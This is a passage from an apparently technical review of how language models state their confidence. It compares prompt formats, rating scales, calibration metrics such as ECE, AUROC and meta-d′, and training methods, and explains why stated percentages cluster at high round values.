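Most of the improvement in ECE also seems to come from lower confidence overall. Moving the answer reduced the average stated percentage by 0.181 and its ECE by 0.179. On the word scale, average confidence fell by 0.268 and ECE by 0.261. When a model is overconfident at almost every level, subtracting the same amount from every confidence lowers the ECE by that amount, even if the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it can't show whether the new position helps the model rank right answers above wrong ones.

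This matters when scoring only the answer a model chose, which is right far more often than one time in four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 80% of the time and its P(True) averages 0.85. Lowering that by the average 16 points would give 0.69, so a model that was overconfident by 5 points would become underconfident by 11. The remedy is easy to try, but it needs checking on labelled questions that resemble the intended use.

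### Right answers and plausible wrong ones

Calibration aside, a confidence score should be higher for a right answer than for a wrong answer to the same question. To test this for stated confidence, Kim and Kang wrote an answer after "Guess:" and had the model fill in only the probability. The answer was either the reference answer or a plausible wrong one taken from another model's reply to the same question. Nothing in the prompt indicated who had written the answer. The table gives the average differences in stated confidence, pooled over the five models.

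| Comparison on the same question | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reference answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| Model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Model's own wrong answer minus the reference answer | +0.008 |
| Reference answer minus an accepted alias (TriviaQA only, both correct) | +0.114 |

The reference answer received higher stated confidence than the plausible wrong one in 32% of pairs, lower in 22%, and the same in 46%. Counting ties as half, stated confidence picked the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than its correctness did. When Kim and Kang replaced each TriviaQA reference answer with its first listed alias, the wrong answers received slightly higher confidence than the correct ones.

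The questions in this test were unusually hard for the models, which makes the result look worse. The plausible wrong answers came from questions that another model had got wrong, and the tested models answered just 24% of these questions correctly. A model that doesn't know the answer is unlikely to recognise it. Stated confidence did vary with an answer's content, averaging 0.183 for answers taken from a different question and 0.761 for plausible wrong ones.

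### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

A stronger claim comes from Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, who argue that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer. For each question, they sampled 30 answers from Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B, both tuned, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to each possible confidence rating after each answer. They then compared every pair of these distributions, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

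$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. It was near zero for most pairs. Seo and colleagues also traced the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, and found that the confidence rating drew less on the answer than on the question.

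Their cutoff for calling two distributions similar, a divergence of 0.1, is lenient. If a model gives "high" a probability of 0.9 after one answer and 0.6 after another, with the rest on "low", the divergence is about 0.06 with natural logarithms or 0.09 with base 2, so the two would count as similar. Many pairs also should match, because two equally wrong answers deserve the same low confidence, and two wordings of one answer deserve the same confidence as each other.

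Given Kim and Kang's results, "nearly independent" is too strong. An answer to the wrong question lowers the stated confidence a great deal, but among plausible answers, the stated confidence seems to depend more on the question than on whether the answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues copied the confidence information they found just after the answer between different questions, so that information could also largely reflect how difficult the question is. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small group of network components and found that they respond to the answer largely regardless of whether it is correct.

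Seo and colleagues developed ADVICE, which fine-tunes a model to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. They took TriviaQA questions that the model could answer and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on these pairs raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.562 to 0.770 on TriviaQA, and from 0.508 to 0.692 on MMLU, which was not in the training data. Without this fine-tuning, telling the model to consider its own answer raised the MMLU figure only to 0.528.

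These gains may not come entirely from greater dependence on the answer. A rival method, ConfTuner, trains the model to minimise a Brier score computed from its confidence ratings, and doesn't explicitly require it to separate right and wrong answers to the same question. On Gemma 2 9B it reached a higher AUROC than ADVICE on all three test sets, including 0.757 against 0.659 on MMLU. Both methods learn from correctness labels, and that may matter more than how the training objective uses the answer. Neither Kim and Kang's supplied-answer test nor Seo and colleagues' divergence test measured P(True), so it is still unknown whether P(True), which is read from token probabilities, separates right answers from plausible wrong ones any better in the same models.

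## Prompts that ask for a percentage

A prompt can ask a model to state its confidence with its answer or afterwards, and for one guess or several. It may ask for a "confidence score" or for "the probability that your answer is correct", and it may include examples. A program can also send the prompt several times and combine the replies.

These choices help explain why early studies disagreed. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reported that stated percentages were badly overconfident, while Tian and colleagues judged them more favourably. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, ran a basic prompt from each study on the same models and questions. The prompt from Tian and colleagues gave better-calibrated percentages, especially in larger models.

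The table paraphrases the main kinds of prompt. The one-guess, several-guess and two-stage prompts come from Tian and colleagues, and the self-probing and multi-step prompts from Xiong and colleagues. The distribution prompt comes from *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025).

| Kind of prompt | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| One guess | The best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct, with nothing else |
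| Several guesses | The two or four best guesses with a probability for each (the program keeps the guess with the highest) |
| Two-stage | Only a guess in the first turn, then in a second turn the probability that it is correct |
| Self-probing | In a new chat that shows the question and a possible answer, a brief examination of the answer and a confidence that it is correct |
| Multi-step | A solution in steps with a confidence for each step (the program multiplies them) |
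| Distribution | Fewer than five possible answers, one of them "None of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1 |

The multi-step score depends on how many steps the model divides the problem into. If the model gives every step 90% confidence, a three-step solution scores 73% and a six-step solution scores 53%.

### Several guesses

Asking for more guesses lowered GPT-4's ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056. The table gives Tian and colleagues' figures. "Scaled" means after temperature scaling, and the last column is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered (higher is better).

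| Guesses | ECE | ECE, scaled | Brier score, scaled | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.165 | 0.843 |
| Two | 0.140 | 0.048 | 0.185 | 0.813 |
| Four | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.185 | 0.815 |

The extra guesses mainly corrected the average level of confidence. Rescaling the one-guess percentages produced most of the same improvement, lowering their ECE to 0.084. Selective accuracy, which depends on how well confidence ranks the answers, did not improve, and the scaled Brier score got worse. Both measures also depend on how many answers are right. Tian and colleagues don't give the accuracy for each prompt, so the small declines could come from worse guesses instead of worse ranking.

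The pattern reversed on TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated with one guess. Asking for four guesses raised its ECE from 0.024 to 0.041, but improved selective accuracy from 0.937 to 0.959. Extra guesses therefore help calibration most when a model is overconfident with one guess.

Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology. They cite a 1985 paper by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston on "considering the opposite", and other research in which people became less overconfident after thinking about alternative answers. Writing down an alternative answer might likewise make a language model less overconfident in its preferred one.

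The layout of the prompt complicates this explanation. In the one-reply version, the model writes its first guess and that guess's probability before its second guess, so it has written no alternatives when it gives the first probability. The benefit must come from the instruction to give several guesses, or from alternatives the model represents internally but has not written. The two-stage version puts all the guesses before the probabilities, but GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ with four guesses was higher in two stages (0.130) than in one (0.065).

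Xiong and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that giving probability to other answers leaves less for the first. However, the several-guess prompt doesn't require the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, Qwen3-4B gave 0.95 to one option and 0.35 to another on a question about advertising rules.

### Probabilities that must sum to one

Wang and colleagues add that requirement. On the advertising question, Qwen3-4B chose the same option under all three prompts but gave it a confidence of 0.98 when asked for one guess, 0.95 when asked for two, and 0.60 when asked for a distribution over all the options. All three prompts asked the model to reason before answering. The next table gives GPT-4.1's ECE and AUROC, in that order, on up to 1,000 questions per set.

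| Question set | One guess | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.053 / 0.679 | 0.041 / 0.822 | 0.073 / 0.812 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 0.172 / 0.715 | 0.092 / 0.798 | 0.045 / 0.812 |
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 0.290 / 0.728 | 0.206 / 0.755 | 0.170 / 0.772 |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnoses) | 0.263 / 0.629 | 0.165 / 0.654 | 0.030 / 0.663 |
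| MedXpertQA (expert medical questions) | 0.564 / 0.551 | 0.402 / 0.583 | 0.290 / 0.656 |

For GPT-4.1, both the level and the ranking of stated confidence improved. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, the distribution prompt cut the ECE from 0.243 to 0.091 but left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.764 and 0.773), so nearly all of the improvement came from a change in the level of confidence.

Requiring the confidences to sum to 100% appears to matter more than having the model list alternatives. When Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B give as many guesses as there were options, with a confidence for each but without this requirement, its ECE on MMLU-Pro was still 0.216. They also found that a longer prompt with detailed advice on weighing uncertainty did not help GPT-4.1 on HotpotQA, where its ECE was 0.301.

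The distribution prompt raised GPT-4.1's ECE on MedQA, which the model answered with 94% accuracy, probably because the prompt lowered confidence that was already about right. On olympiad maths, the prompt lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653, and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues attribute this to maths solutions leaving little room for several plausible answers. Further training with a reward for correct answers and good Brier scores recovered most of the loss, but isn't an option for users who can only change the prompt.

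### With the answer or afterwards

Tian and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage prompts only on GPT-3.5. The table gives the ECE.

| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, probability in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, probability in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses, probabilities in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
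| Four guesses, probabilities in a second turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |

When the model gave one guess, asking for the percentage in a second turn made calibration worse on every dataset. It also lowered selective accuracy, for example from 0.744 to 0.677 on SciQ, so the extra calibration error came from more than a uniform shift in stated confidence.

It is unclear why the delay should matter. If GPT-3.5 stores its confidence just after the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues found for Gemma 3 27B, that confidence would still be available in a second turn, and the difference would come from how the model converts it to a number.

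Asking for the percentage after the model has answered can also work well. Xiong and colleagues found that self-probing gave the most consistent improvement over a basic prompt on GPT-4, while the several-guess prompt did best on GPT-3.5. They based self-probing on the idea that people find others' mistakes more easily than their own. Unlike the two-stage prompt, self-probing uses a new chat, so the answer is no longer in the assistant's turn, and it asks the model to examine the answer before giving a percentage. Either difference could explain the better result.

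### Wording, explanations and examples

Yang and colleagues tested 17 prompts on 11 tuned models and 10 question sets, and averaged the results separately for small and large models. The small models were Gemma 1.1 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B. The large ones were Llama 3 70B, three Qwen1.5 models with 32 to 110 billion parameters, and three GPT models.

Asking for the probability that the answer is correct, instead of a score for how confident the model is, was one of the simplest changes and helped the small models most. Worked examples, several guesses and combinations of techniques made their scores less reliable. The large models did best with a combined prompt, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, told the model to consider the difficulty of the task and the limits of its knowledge, and showed five example scores spread over the scale. This prompt reduced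 the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 7 percentage points.

When prompts included examples, some models copied the example scores, so Yang and colleagues discarded every reply whose score matched one of them. The problem is that this also removed replies in which the model arrived at the same score independently, so prompts with and without examples were judged on different selections of answers.

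Yang and colleagues measured calibration, the variety of the scores and how much the scores changed between question sets, but not whether confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. A prompt can make scores more varied without making them more informative, so it is still unknown whether the combined prompt improves ranking. Yang and colleagues also found that larger models were better calibrated, mostly because they were right more often and only slightly because they were less confident.

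*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) uses the one-guess prompt without reasoning because it was competitive with more complex prompts for many combinations of model, dataset and metric.

### The same request in other words

A useful confidence score should change little when the prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models on 4,000 factual questions. After a model answered a question, they used seven different prompts to ask for its confidence. The prompts varied the numeric range, replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or offered a list of phrases such as "Highly Likely".

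Across the seven versions, confidence in the same answer had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points over the nine models. The average was 5 to 6 points for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B and 25 points for OLMo 2 7B, slightly below the 27 points for random numbers. For one question about a children's TV series, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer ranged from 5% to 95%. Some of the spread may be an artefact, because the printed "certainty" prompt asks for a number from 0 to 10, although the paper describes the scale as 0 to 1.

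When Xia and colleagues reworded only the answer request, stated confidence varied by about 3 points, compared with about 6 for P(True) and 8 for answer probability. They conclude that stated confidence is more sensitive to prompts than the other two measures, but they base this on rewording the confidence request for stated confidence and the answer request for the others. Anyone who keeps the confidence request fixed would therefore see much less variation in stated confidence.

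Stable scores can also be uninformative, because a model that writes 95% every time is perfectly stable. OLMo 2 32B's stated confidence varied by less than 8 points, but its AUROC was 0.506, about what chance would give.

To test whether confidence depends on the answer, they also measured how much more it differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. This extra difference was 0.065 for stated confidence, below the 0.091 for random numbers, and 0.229 for P(True). P(True) therefore responds more to an answer's meaning than stated confidence does, although this measure doesn't show whether P(True) is higher for correct answers.

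### One reply or several

Changing the prompt often lowers ECE without improving ranking. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It got 93.6% right and gave every answer 100% confidence. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence scores could not separate right answers from wrong ones because they were all the same.

Sampling several replies helped ranking more. The table gives GPT-3.5's average results on five question sets.

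| Method | Replies | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, stated percentage | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Several-guess prompt, stated percentage | 1 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Agreement, same prompt repeated | 5 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, question paraphrased each time | 5 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Agreement, with misleading hints | 5 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

The misleading hints suggest a possible answer to the model, on the theory that a model that is unsure will change its mind.

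Most of the gain over the several-guess prompt comes from GSM8K, where repeated sampling reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.59 for the several-guess prompt. On the other four datasets, repeated sampling averaged 0.68 and the several-guess prompt 0.67, even though repeated sampling used five times the computation.

Sampling and stated confidence can also be combined. One way is to weight each reply's vote by its percentage. If reply $i$ gives answer $\hat{y}_i$ with confidence $c_i$, the score for an answer $y$ is

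$$C(y) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y]\, c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Suppose three replies say "Canberra" with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two say "Sydney" with 0.7 and 0.5. Plain agreement gives "Canberra" 3 / 5 = 0.60, and weighting each reply by its confidence gives 2.3 / 3.5 = 0.66. A flaw in the weighted formula is that five replies of "Canberra" at 0.3 each score 1.0, because the confidences cancel. A simple average of the confidences would give 0.3.

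Another method, Pair-Rank, uses only the order of the guesses in each reply. It chooses the probabilities that best fit these orders, assuming that answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ with probability $P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))$. If there are two candidate answers and "Canberra" comes first in four out of five replies, its estimated probability is 0.8.

With five replies from GPT-4 on each of six question sets, Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069, against 0.120 for plain agreement. The ECE of 0.028 that Xiong and colleagues also mention is Pair-Rank's result on a single set. The weighted vote had a higher AUROC than plain agreement on five of the six sets, but its AUROC of 0.41 on GSM8K lowered its average to 0.669, the same as plain agreement's. Pair-Rank averaged 0.676. Pair-Rank, the best-calibrated method, ignored the percentages and used only the ranking, although Xiong and colleagues present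 these results as a case for including stated confidence.

### Results on newer models

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues repeat the comparison between the multi-guess and one-guess prompts on four models released in 2025: two versions of Qwen3, GPT-4.1 and an updated DeepSeek-V3. They test each model on five question sets, which gives 20 comparisons.

| Prompt | Lower ECE than one guess | Higher AUROC than one guess |
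|---|---|---|
| Two guesses | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Distribution | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Asking for two guesses reliably improved calibration on these models but improved ranking much less reliably, similar to the SciQ result for GPT-4 in 2023. On average, the distribution prompt lowered the ECE by 0.18 and raised the AUROC by 0.04, though some of the AUROC gains were as small as 0.001. The three cases where it failed to lower the ECE were all on MedQA.

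Wang and colleagues also combined up to 16 sampled replies on MMLU-Pro. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence did about as well as counting answers when the prompt asked for one guess, but gave better Brier scores when it asked for two guesses or a distribution over answers. These results still give some support to combining sampling with stated confidence, provided the model considers alternatives.

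The evidence for the other effects is weaker on recent models. Wang and colleagues always asked for confidence together with the answer, and Xia and colleagues always asked after it, so neither study shows whether the timing matters for newer models. The newest model that Xia and colleagues tested is from early 2025. They report how much the wording changed the scores, but not which wording gave the best calibration. Yang and colleagues based their advice about wording and examples on models from January to July 2024.

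Using the same prompt with another model does not guarantee good calibration either. The one-guess prompt that produced well-calibrated percentages from GPT-4 on TriviaQA produced poorly calibrated ones on average across the five small models Kim and Kang tested, including Qwen3.5-9B.

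## Why stated percentages cluster at round and high values

Models mostly state their confidence as one of a few round, high percentages. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that the models they tested mainly wrote multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and newer models do the same. This makes stated percentages less useful, because users can't tell which answers to check if a model gives 95% to nearly all of them.

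### How few values models use

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) counted the confidence values that six models stated on the usual scale from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The models answered 1,000 MMLU questions, 1,319 maths problems from GSM8K and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, and gave an integer confidence value after each answer. The table averages the results across the three sets.

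| Model | Most common value | Share of replies | Accuracy at that value | Overall accuracy | Share of top three values | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% | 88.6% | 19 |
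| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% | 90.3% | 15 |

Three values covered 78% to 92% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies spanned only about 12 points of the scale.

High confidence is partly reasonable, since a model that is right 81% of the time should often be confident. But knowing that a model gave an answer its most common rating does little to help predict whether that answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, and on 78% of all its answers. For the other five models, the difference was 3 or 4 percentage points.

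The accuracy figures need some caution because GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the GSM8K problems, while GPT-4 had solved 93.6% in Xiong and colleagues' tests three years earlier. The grading may have marked some right answers wrong, which would make high confidence look less justified than it was. Some results are also inconsistent. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but its figures show that about 60% of Gemini's wrong answers had a confidence of 100. No correct answer can rank above those, so the AUROC can't be much higher than 0.6. Neither problem affects the counts of which values the models wrote, because those don't depend on grading.

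### Meta-d′ and the efficiency ratio

When most answers share two or three confidence values, ECE depends heavily on where the bin edges fall. Dai and Wang therefore also use meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well an observer tells two kinds of thing apart. Here the two kinds are the model's right and wrong answers.

The researcher picks a cutoff and calls every confidence above it "high". If $H$ is the share of correct answers with high confidence and $F$ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

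$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose 80% of a model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones get high confidence. Then meta-d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37 after rounding. If the two shares were equal, it would be 0, because confidence would carry no information about correctness.

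A model may spot its errors more easily when the questions are easy for it. The efficiency ratio corrects for this by dividing meta-d′ by d′, which measures how well the model does the task. If d′ were 2 in the example, the ratio would be 0.68. A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence uses all the information behind its answers, and a lower ratio means some of that information is lost.

Dai and Wang simplify the usual method, which fits meta-d′ to ratings at several cutoffs. They rescale each confidence score to run from 0 to 1, then use a single cutoff of either 0.9 or 0.95. They also calculate d′ from the confidence scores, where the usual method uses the answers. Their ratios are therefore a rough guide to how scales compare, and it would be a mistake to read a ratio of 0.92 as 92% of the available information.

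### Changing the scale

The efficiency ratio was highest on a scale from 0 to 20. Dai and Wang changed only the range in the prompt and kept the meaning of its endpoints. The last column of the table averages the six models and Llama 3 8B, which Dai and Wang added for this test.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
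| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Every model did better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, and the ECE of the six main models fell by 0.02 to 0.04. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point across the scales. For the two models that Dai and Wang also ran at higher temperatures, the advantage of the 0–20 scale stayed the same.

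A 0–20 scale has 21 values, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100. A model that already rounds to fives therefore loses no resolution by switching to it, and the gain has to come from using the values more evenly. GPT-5.2 used them more evenly on MMLU. Multiples of five made up 94% of its replies on the 0–100 scale and 61% on the 0–20 scale, and the entropy of its replies rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits. An even spread over 21 values would have 4.39 bits.

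The fixed cutoff makes the ratios harder to compare across scales. With a cutoff of 0.9, the high scores are 10 on the 0–10 scale, 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale, and 91 to 100 on the 0–100 scale. AUROC needs no cutoff, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale. The fall in ECE doesn't depend on the cutoff, so the 0–20 scale is worth trying, although the improvement is small.

The cutoff matters more when the scale has a high minimum. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. Dai and Wang attribute the drop to the models still writing numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. But some of it may come from the cutoff, because a 95 on this scale becomes 0.875 after rescaling. A model that writes 95 on both scales therefore has "high" confidence on the original scale but not on this one.

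Odd ranges better test whether models prefer round numbers for their own sake. In the next table, about a fifth of the values on each scale are multiples of five. Each cell gives GPT-5.2 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro second. "Out of range" means more than 5% of the scale's width beyond either end.

| Scale | Multiples of five | Out of range | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 94.2% / 96.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.92 / 0.74 |
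| 0–97 | 89.1% / 93.8% | 0.5% / 0.8% | 0.90 / 0.72 |
| 0–73 | 76.8% / 82.4% | 1.8% / 4.1% | 0.85 / 0.67 |
| 3–38 | 58.3% / 65.2% | 8.6% / 18.3% | 0.72 / 0.50 |

The 0–97 scale, on which the models were told that 97 meant absolute certainty, gives the clearest result. Gemini had expressed absolute certainty in 68% of its replies on the normal scale. On the 0–97 scale, 93.8% of its replies were multiples of five, so at most 6.2% could have been 97. Gemini seems to have been picking familiar numbers more than placing its certainty on the scale.

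### Small models at the ceiling

Clustering is most extreme in small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 TriviaQA questions and told them to state a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the percentages were 95 or higher, and the rate ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never wrote a number below 50. The models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

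The few replies below the ceiling carried some information, and the AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Cacioli argues that such a signal is unusable in practice because it is the same for almost every input.

Cacioli also had the models choose their confidence from a list of ten phrases instead of giving a percentage, but five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. This was probably because the prompt told them to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without reasoning, but didn't tell them to answer the question first. The test therefore doesn't show whether phrases would avoid the ceiling.

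A shorter numeric scale doesn't remove the clustering at high values. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model rated its certainty on a scale where 5 meant certain. When it should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 80% of the time on this scale, compared with 14% when it used words and 27% when it could decline to answer.

Fine-tuning can make a model give fewer near-maximum confidence ratings, but only if the training data include low ratings. The planned version of Cacioli's Gemma 3 4B training kept only questions where the most common of the ten sampled answers was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining confidence targets were high, and after training the share of near-maximum ratings was still 98.4%.

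Restoring the discarded questions cut that share to 49.8%. This version almost always wrote 5% or 95%, because 85% of its training questions had either no correct samples (a target of 5%) or ten (a target of 95%). Its answers rated 95% were right 77% of the time and those rated 5% were right 22% of the time, so it had learned to sort answers into two groups but not to give them accurate percentages.

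### Training with a calibration reward

Reinforcement learning can reward a model directly for well-calibrated percentages, but it has trouble getting the model to use numbers it rarely writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses to each question in a maths training set from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at high values for wrong answers too.

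They then trained Qwen3-8B with a method called RLCR. Its reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. During training the ECE fell, but the AUROC didn't rise. The model kept choosing among a few values for each question, so it could lower its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

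Wang and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose the model writes confidence value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and the expected calibration reward for that value is $u_i$. The model computes a logit $\eta_i$ for each value, and the slope of the average reward $J$ with respect to that logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Because of the factor $\pi_i$, training barely strengthens a value the model rarely samples, even if its expected reward is high. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0.40 with probability 0.02. The expected reward is higher for 0.40 by $(0.95-0.40)^2 \approx 0.30$, but the slope towards it is only 0.006. If the model wrote each value half the time, the slope would be 0.076, about 13 times larger.

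The trained model's confidence also changed little with difficulty. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

RLCR improved ranking on benchmarks, although the training curves show no improvement. On eight separate maths benchmarks, the average AUROC rose from 0.719 for the original model to 0.824 after RLCR, and the ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.145. On eight general reasoning benchmarks, the AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.694. The model can still learn when low values are scarce, but it learns more slowly.

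To fix the shortage, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the share of samples that were correct and its own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, a correct response gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then train on an equal number of responses for each target value, so the model practises writing numbers across the whole scale. With this step before RLCR, the ECE on the maths benchmarks was 0.086 and the AUROC 0.863.

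These results also qualify the advice to use a 0–20 scale. Wang and colleagues ran the same training with confidence in steps of 0.05 (21 values) and in steps of 0.01. The finer steps gave a lower ECE on the maths benchmarks (0.086 against 0.121) and almost the same AUROC. A fine scale seems to cause fewer problems once a model has been trained to use it.

### Where the habit comes from

One possible cause is how often each number appears in training text. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) found that percentages in the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text, spike at 50%, 95% and 100%. Many of the 95s may come from the phrase "95% confidence interval", which doesn't describe how sure a writer is of an answer. In four of Dai and Wang's six models, the most common stated value was 95 or 100.

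Dai and Wang favour this explanation. They found that multiples of five held 92% of the probability among the top candidate tokens in Llama 4 Maverick and 94% in Qwen3-235B. But at temperature 0 a model writes its most probable number, so these figures mostly reflect what the model wrote and don't show where the preference came from. If frequency were the only cause, the models would have often replied 50, but they rarely gave values that low.

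Human rounding habits may also contribute to the clustering. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research showing that people treat multiples of five as round numbers, say 50 when they mean 47, and use round numbers to be less committal when they don't know the exact value. These habits would explain why stated percentages are often multiples of five, but not why they are high. This explanation is also hard to separate from the first, because models learn human rounding from the text that people write.

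Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence of imitation. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence rating. They compared gradients to estimate which documents had more influence on the stated number. For OLMo 2 13B, the documents about the question had more influence in 44% of comparisons, so general talk about confidence mattered more slightly more often. For the smaller OLMo 2 7B, the documents about the question had more influence in 59% of comparisons. These estimates are noisy for single documents, and the difference between two closely related models suggests that imitation varies a lot.

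Tuning is the most likely reason the percentages are so high. In the MMLU experiments described earlier, tuned models' percentages were much worse calibrated than those of their base versions, and the tuned models endorsed most answers they were shown. The studies of ceilings can't confirm this, because they don't compare tuned models with untuned ones. Cacioli included the base version of Llama 3 8B, but it didn't state a confidence in preliminary tests. *Wired for Overconfidence* covers only tuned models and leaves the comparison of training stages to future work.

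The type of tuning probably matters as well. When Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for correct answers, its ECE barely changed on maths (0.344 to 0.315) and got slightly worse on general reasoning (0.469 to 0.515). This kind of training does not reward a model for stating a lower number when it is unsure. The Gemma experiment is consistent with this, since Gemma's ratings fell only after training included examples of low confidence. Plausibly, text and human habits determine which numbers are familiar, while tuning pushes models towards the highest of them and rarely teaches them when to choose a lower one. Testing this would require asking for percentages in the same way at each stage of one model's training.

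## Scoring hedges and other words of uncertainty

To score a hedge such as "probably", researchers must find it in the reply, turn it into a number, and compare that number with a reference, usually whether the answer was correct. Researchers differ in how they do each step, and their choices affect how well a model appears to hedge.

### Finding the hedge

The easiest approach is to tell the model where to put its words of uncertainty. Tian and colleagues had the model pick one phrase from a list and write it after "Confidence:". Strictly speaking, such a phrase is stated confidence, not a hedge, but turning it into a number raises the same problem.

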